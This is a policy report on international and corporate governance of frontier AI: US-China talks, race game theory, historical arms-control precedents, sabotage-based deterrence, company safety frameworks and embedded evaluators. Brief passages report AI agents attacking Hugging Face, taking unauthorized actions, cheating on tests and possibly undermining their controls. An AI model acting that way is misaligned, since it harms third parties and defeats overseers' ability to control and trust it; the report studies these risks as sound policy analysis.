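The two leaders discussed AI at each of their three meetings between May and November 2026. During the first, in Beijing, Bessent said that officials from both countries were working on a protocol to stop criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He also said the United States must keep its lead and avoid stifling innovation (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

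The first session of the US-China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI took place in September as part of the regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi made the dialogue official at the Washington summit later that month. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would tell the other.

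The United States and China differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese government's English text calls it AI throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

Trump backed away from the idea of cooperation about a week after the summit, when he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety as he announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the dialogue continued, and on 10 November Bessent said the next exchange, in Shenzhen, would cover how each country tests advanced models before release. He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury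 Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The American side claimed two agreements from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said on his return that the two sides had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

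This second agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but Bessent described its scope inconsistently. He said at one point that it covered "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that it covered only "major" military operations, which would leave out most of what armed drones do. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention a military agreement. It reports Xi's view that the countries should coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Xi and Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments confirmed the agreement.

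Neither Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Xinhua's mentions a shared test for models or an opening date for the incident channel. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Even a well-run channel would have a limited purpose. If a Chinese company's agents broke into an American power grid, a quick call from Beijing might persuade Washington that it wasn't under attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and OpenAI took more than a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. The channel also wouldn't slow the research that produces such agents.

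ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts between the two countries as an effort to make their relations more durable. If officials already meet regularly, they could negotiate a limit on research faster. For now, though, both governments treat AI as a field of economic and military competition. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that this makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together", although both want to avoid a catastrophe.

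### What other governments pay for

A government's spending is a useful check on what it says about AI risk. Britain, the EU and India have all hosted or funded work on AI safety, and all three are also paying for more AI.

| Government | Public money for AI | Public money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion for its national AI plan, promised in the June 2025 spending review | About £66 million a year for the AI Security Institute |
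| EU | About €1 billion a year through its research and digital programmes | About €9 million for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models, tendered in 2025 |
| India | About 10,372 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, approved in March 2024 | About 20 crore rupees ($2.5 million) of that total, for "safe and trusted AI" |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different periods and governments also pay for some safety research through general science budgets. The EU's figure also leaves out the salaries of the officials who enforce the AI Act. But India's two numbers come from a single budget, which allocates 0.2% to safety and nearly half to computing capacity.

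Britain provides the best evidence that warnings have changed what a government does. Its institute was set up in 2023 as a direct response to concern about frontier models, and has since tested many of them, including for the cheating described earlier. But Britain is also paying for new supercomputers, so its government seems to have taken the warnings as a reason to understand AI better rather than to have less of it.

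### The nearest cases to a halt

California came close to regulating research itself. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill's supporters were openly worried about catastrophe, and it defined the harms it targeted as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on infrastructure and similar disasters. But a developer that met the conditions could still have trained its model, so even this bill would not have capped capabilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not their uses were risky.

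The US government's most forceful step was to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026. This showed that a government can act against a leading developer within days, but it wasn't a case of a state giving up research, since the company had already trained the models and customers had them back in less than three weeks.

Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some frontier training in 2026, but they appear to have made those decisions themselves. In September, the month OpenAI paused, Trump told reporters there was little need to slow down.

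## When do states give up a dangerous technology?

A government can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still decide to race to build it. If its rival will build the technology anyway, a government that holds back gives up the lead and removes only part of the danger. Whether this is a good reason to race depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how much the lead is worth and what the rival does.

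### A race between two states

An illustrative game with invented numbers shows how these fit together. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A lead in AI is worth 10. They share it equally if both race or both hold back, while a state that races alone gets all of it. A catastrophe costs each state 100, and its probability is p if both race, 0.6p if one does and 0.1p if neither does. Each state can then expect:

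| Its own choice | If the rival races | If the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 5 − 100p | 10 − 60p |
| Hold back | −60p | 5 − 10p |

If the rival races, a state that also races gains 5, its share of the lead, but raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.6p to p, which lowers its expected payoff by 40p. Racing is better if 5 > 40p, which means p is below 12.5%. If the rival holds back, racing again gains the state 5, because it gets the whole lead instead of half, but raises the probability from 0.1p to 0.6p, which lowers its expected payoff by 50p. Racing is then better only if p is below 10%.

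| p | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 7 | −3 | 4.5 |
| 11% | −6 | 3.4 | −6.6 | 3.9 |
| 20% | −15 | −2 | −12 | 3 |

At 5%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get nothing, although each would have got 4.5 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is the temptation to race, which remains even when a state fully trusts its rival. A promise not to race won't hold, but a penalty of more than 2.5 for racing alone would remove the temptation.

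At 11%, each state wants to do what the other does, and the obstacle to holding back is mistrust. A state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than about 55% likely to do the same. Some AI executives talk as if they were in this position. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes this exchange as its starting point.

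At 20%, each state does best by holding back even if its rival races, so neither needs a treaty. Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that people should control nuclear launches may be a real example. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out that each side thought restraint was a good idea whatever the other did.

Whether a government races depends on what its leaders believe p to be. If one government thinks the risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%, the first will race, and the second will hold back and expect to lose 12. Agreement between governments about the risk can therefore matter as much as a high estimate of it.

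The thresholds also depend on what the lead is worth. Doubling the lead's value to 20 doubles the thresholds to 20% and 25%. If the lead is worth 100, equal to the loss from a catastrophe, racing is the best choice at any probability short of certainty. Some strategists think a lead is worth that much, because the first country to build superintelligence might dominate all the others. An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that the race has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy AI advances, so a lead is worth much less than governments suppose.

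Another assumption is that one state racing alone creates 60% of the danger that two would. The figure might instead be 90%. Racing alone would then be worthwhile only if the danger from a two-state race were below 6.25%, but joining a race that had already started would be worthwhile up to 50%. Between those levels, a state benefits from racing only if the other races, so mistrust becomes the obstacle over most of the range that worries people. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for loss of control, where one escaped system could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

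### What the economic models add

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let competitors choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. A number called enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, n teams produce a disaster with probability

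1 − μ/(e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers these to zero and 60%.

This race becomes more dangerous when the teams know more about capabilities. With two bitter rivals and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if the teams know neither capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to skimp on safety. This seems to count against transparency, which most people who want a slowdown also support.

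But these teams choose once and can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety improves at a steady rate. The results fall into the same three regions as in the game above: only racing can last when the danger is low, either racing or restraint can last at intermediate levels, and only restraint can last at high levels. The firms care only about profit, and they restrain themselves because a disaster would end it. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which is a concern when companies keep their strongest models internal.

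Even good monitoring can delay a stop. *Racing to Ruin* models a race between firms in which stopping is permanent, and a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may wait for the rival to go first. Trust matters more than monitoring, because if each firm thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, they race until disaster is certain, although both would rather have stopped.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the speed of AI development comes from rivalry. He uses the takeoff period and the 75% risk from his work on pausing, but assumes three competing companies. If they race, they finish in 18 months. A shared rule that maximised their combined payoff would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

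These outcomes differ for two reasons. Each company bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, and arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. If the prize no longer depended on speed, the companies would take 55 months, with a 12% risk. The risk from racing also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 81% with four. One company's restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, instead of 5%, lowers the racing risk only to about 54%, partly because they respond by racing faster.

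These figures don't measure how strong competition really is, because Gan set its strength to produce the 18-month race he began with. The direction of the results is more credible, because *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In the paper's model, once the market is large enough, firms race towards AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. Both states may do the same in the two-state game between 5% and 12.5%.

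*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may delay deployment, rather than rush it, to learn from a rival's experience. There is little evidence on how people behave in AI races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links players' risk-taking to their position in the race, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and the players' risks affected only themselves.

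### The atmosphere check

In a few past cases, people feared a technology and had to decide whether to go on. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller warned colleagues planning the American atomic bomb that its heat might start a fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, travelled to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon found faults in Teller's assumptions. A 1946 report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller explained that the reaction would die out because the air would radiate energy away faster than the reaction could produce it.

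Compton told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculation put the chance close to zero and the project went ahead, so nobody knows whether he could have stopped it during a war against a country that might have been building its own bomb.

The case resembles AI in that people who wanted to build the technology judged its danger, largely in secret. But they were worried about one mechanism and knew the physics that governed it, whereas no equation predicts what goals a frontier model will have. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 30,000 times Compton's limit, but it is a personal judgement, so a government that doubts it has no calculation to check.

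Calculations can also be wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would be inert added to the explosion.

### Nuclear test bans

Fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists then measured radioactive strontium from bomb tests in children's teeth. Anyone could verify this harm, and it was affecting voters in the countries doing the testing.

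The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. In 1963 the three countries signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests because small ones were hard to tell from earthquakes with the instruments of the time, and the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviets would allow three.

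The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but not the arms race. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests underground, after signing the treaty. France and China didn't sign and kept testing in the air until 1974 and 1980, respectively. A 1996 treaty to ban all tests has never come into force, although only North Korea is known to have tested a weapon in the 25 years after 1998. By the late 1990s, the major powers had large arsenals and could study them with computers, so they gave up much less by stopping.

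Like a nuclear test, a large training run is an expensive and fairly visible step towards a more dangerous capability. But a limit on large runs might push research into smaller ones, much as the 1963 test ban treaty pushed tests underground. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Senior American officials said it had surprised them.

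### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biologist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumours might escape and spread. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied.

The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. They also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. The main American funder of medical research turned these agreements into rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the expected harm did not appear.

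Asilomar shows that researchers can pause work they suspect is dangerous before anyone has been hurt. But it was an unusually easy case. The field was small, the pause lasted months, and most of the scientists depended on public grants that a funder could withdraw. The organisers also left biological weapons off the agenda.

When AI researchers asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading company agreed. Paul Berg, who helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, had warned of this kind of problem in *Nature* in 2008. He advised scientists to settle rules for a new technology early, because it would be too late once companies dominated the field, as they have dominated frontier AI for years.

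### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. His advisers thought the weapons were slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attack. It also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer states could copy. In the game's terms, a lead in biological weapons was worth so little that the United States was better off holding back whatever the Soviet Union did.

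The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme's scientists used new genetic techniques to try to make more dangerous germs. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

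Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were hiding a programme too. So even a sincere renunciation may not reassure a rival who can't check it.

This is the most worrying precedent for an unverified AI agreement, because AI work is also easy to pass off as civilian. A data centre that serves customers can also train a model, and the same model can write software or attack it. A decision to give up AI would also not be as easy as Nixon's, because both Washington and Beijing think AI has enormous economic and military value.

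### What helped, and how AI compares

| Case | Agreed evidence of harm | Value of what people gave up | Could others check? | Main actors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere check | Calculation showed no danger | Very high | No | One wartime project | Work continued |
| Partial test ban | Strong | Moderate, as underground tests continued | Yes | Three states | Largely kept by its signatories |
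| Asilomar | Suspicion only | Low, for a short pause | Partly, through funders | A small research field | Kept, then relaxed |
| Biological weapons | Widely accepted | Low for the United States | No | Two superpowers | One side cheated |
| Frontier AI | Disputed | Very high | Partly | A few companies, mostly in two countries | No limit yet |

Four famous cases can't prove what causes restraint, but they fit the game fairly well. Evidence of harm raises leaders' estimates of p and brings them closer together. Low military value reduces the temptation to cheat, and verification matters most when the value is high enough to create that temptation. No major power in these cases gave up a technology that it thought was decisive and that its rivals could still build in secret.

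The condition AI meets best is a small number of actors. If each rival has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 90% with one rival and 59% with five. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes that cooperation on a pause between two leading powers would be easier because there would be few players and a large shared stake. This advantage may not last if training a dangerous model becomes cheap.

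Verification is harder to judge. A nuclear test ban became easier to enforce as seismologists got better at detecting underground tests. Gan argues that an AI pause would become harder to enforce, because chips keep accumulating while the agreement holds and a country that cheats can catch up with the frozen frontier sooner. In his example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months after two years. Cooperation stops being worthwhile for both sides once the catch-up time falls below about 7 months, in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 32, and doubling it means the agreement never works. The dates depend on invented national payoffs, but the problem would affect any pause that left chip production alone.

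Inspectors also have to see enough to detect cheating without learning secrets that help their own side. Gan leaves this constraint out of his model, although it is one explanation for why arms control is rare.

Of the conditions that lead states to give up a dangerous technology, AI does worst on evidence and value, and a government can make the value problem worse by talking up what AI would bring the winner. Such talk can feed a security dilemma, in which what one state does to feel safe makes its rival feel less safe. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who announce that the winner will take everything may provoke the race they fear.

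### Deterrence by sabotage

If states can't trust each other to hold back, perhaps they could force each other to. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering a devastating reply.

MAIM starts from the claim that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, because sole control of it might allow the rival to dominate everyone else. The threatened state would disrupt the project first. It might start with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try to build superintelligence.

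Under the proposal, governments would make these threats more predictable by telling each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate. They could also build data centres far from cities and let rivals verify what happens inside. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) stresses that sabotage under MAIM comes before the harm, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after it. It compares this sabotage to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

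Critics have disputed almost every step. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, object that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves incrementally and no single advance obviously justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI research with no people involved would be a clear enough threshold. They add that vague threats can work, since no rival has tested how destructive a cyberattack would have to be before the United States responded with nuclear weapons. But companies are automating their research gradually, so outsiders may struggle to tell when people no longer play a meaningful part in it.

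A state also has to be able to see when a rival crosses the line. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much and is much easier to hide. A government could miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a cloud-computing service for one and bomb it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each mistake more damaging.

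The threat may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if American leaders believed this, they would carry on despite the threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States could then threaten only missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

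Perhaps the most serious objection, from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, is that a state whose project is sabotaged loses roughly what it would have lost by stopping. Suppose that, in the game, sabotage defeats half of all attempts to race alone and returns both states to where they would have been if neither had raced. The racer's expected extra gain and the extra danger both halve, so the 10% threshold stays the same. The threat of sabotage deters racing only if a failed attempt leaves a state worse off than never having tried, for example through wasted investment or a wider conflict.

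Sabotage could still reduce the danger even if it deters no one. In this example, it lowers the probability that a lone racer causes a catastrophe from 0.6p to 0.35p, provided the attack doesn't start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that MAIM could slow a determined state by forcing it to spend money on defences. They see deterrence as a route to agreements, because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections.

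Other RAND researchers would rather make the lead less valuable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the United States resilient enough that it would not be decisive if a rival reached AGI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. In the game, a less valuable lead lowers both thresholds, so states hold back at risks that would not otherwise have stopped them. This resilience would protect a country much less against losing control of its own systems than against a rival's AGI, but it would give the country less reason to hurry.

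## What rules govern AI developers now?

Frontier developers work under their own promises, a voluntary agreement with the White House, US state laws, the EU's AI Act and Chinese rules on public AI services. Most of these rules matter mainly when a company releases a model, and none requires the company to prove that training will be safe before it starts.

### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published plan for models that could cause a catastrophe. It names the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, called thresholds, and the safeguards the company intends to have when a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the current version on 2 December. It has four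 thresholds:

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filters, exemptions only for trusted users, constant testing for jailbreaks, protection of the weights |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need | The same protections for more kinds of request, and advice to governments on early detection |
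| Misaligned AI in important roles | Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely | Public reports on what its models can and tend to do, and how it monitors them |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests, ambitious security projects, outside review |

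Anthropic also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry. For example, it thinks that once AI can automate research, a developer should have a strong argument that neither a foreign government nor the developer's own chief executive could use the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it can't promise to meet that standard alone, citing competition.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. The decision needs approval from the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating similar risks anyway.

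Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold if it has a clear lead and no rival is about to build such a model. It also promises a delay if every rival at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic hasn't matched. Neither promise applies if even one serious rival lacks such measures, although Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

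On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had met the research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it. Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop, but it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. It's unclear whether a finding about future models triggers that duty.

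On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). A pause on release doesn't by itself stop a company from training such models or using them internally.

For internal models, the policy relies mostly on disclosure. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than any it has analysed publicly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also covers a review before internal use begins. That review could prevent an accident, but the published analysis might come too late. OpenAI's agents, for example, went from their new message board to an attack on Hugging Face in about three days.

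Nobody outside Anthropic can punish it for breaking the policy. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year a third party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were wise. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as one that lets the trust demand an outside review. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the employee who led February's rewrite says Anthropic could always revise its commitments, and accepts that the company had let people see them as "binding ourselves to the mast".

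The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. Models with "high" capability need adequate safeguards before release, and those with "critical" capability also need them during development. A group of OpenAI staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that the work could pose critical cybersecurity risks, so the critical level seems to have had some effect. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at dangerous thresholds, Axios reported.

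### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei took the idea partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. In October, a team from METR started work at Anthropic on these terms, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and office space and can use internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their reports.

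Anthropic redacted much of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed-up, but METR had the right to disclose that and to say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know which conclusions rest on hidden evidence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether its July models might already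 have crossed the early warning threshold, which an evaluator under Anthropic's control would have been unlikely to do.

Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture has plenty of staff, but it has its own conflict of interest because it makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

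OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which included giving the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

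Transluce has published its terms in the most useful detail. For six weeks from early December, its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves the staff and can ask them to remove non-public information from the report. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the agreement bars it from publishing any results about internal-only models. Those are the models that worry OpenAI's own employees most. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

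Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx as saying that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the arrangements plausibly satisfy the White House accord but not Altman's promise.

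### The White House and the Commerce Department

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack other systems in unintended ways.
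- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The accord covers more of a model's life cycle than most laws do, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies are accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

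The government also tests some models itself. In May 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation expanded its agreements with AI companies to evaluate models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release.

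Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished the framework by their August deadline but wouldn't say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy may be sensible for test questions that would help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for the basic terms, because without them nobody can tell what a company has to do to pass.

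Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which don't require a company's consent. These controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies a technology to foreigners. A public AI service has users all over the world, so Anthropic took both models off the market. The government then worked with the company on stronger security, and the models returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice, although the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

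Congress wrote the export laws to protect national security and foreign policy, and they contain no standard for how safe a model should be. They might apply to some uses of a model inside the company that developed it, because giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology can count as an export. But they wouldn't stop the company's American staff from running a dangerous model in an American data centre.

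### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turns parts of the companies' own frameworks into law. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model evading control.

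Unusually, SB 53 covers models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries of their assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

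SB 53 leaves the most important decisions to the developer, which chooses its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The document that legally binds a company may also be different from the policy the public knows. Anthropic, for example, addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so breaking a promise in its better-known policy doesn't automatically break the law.

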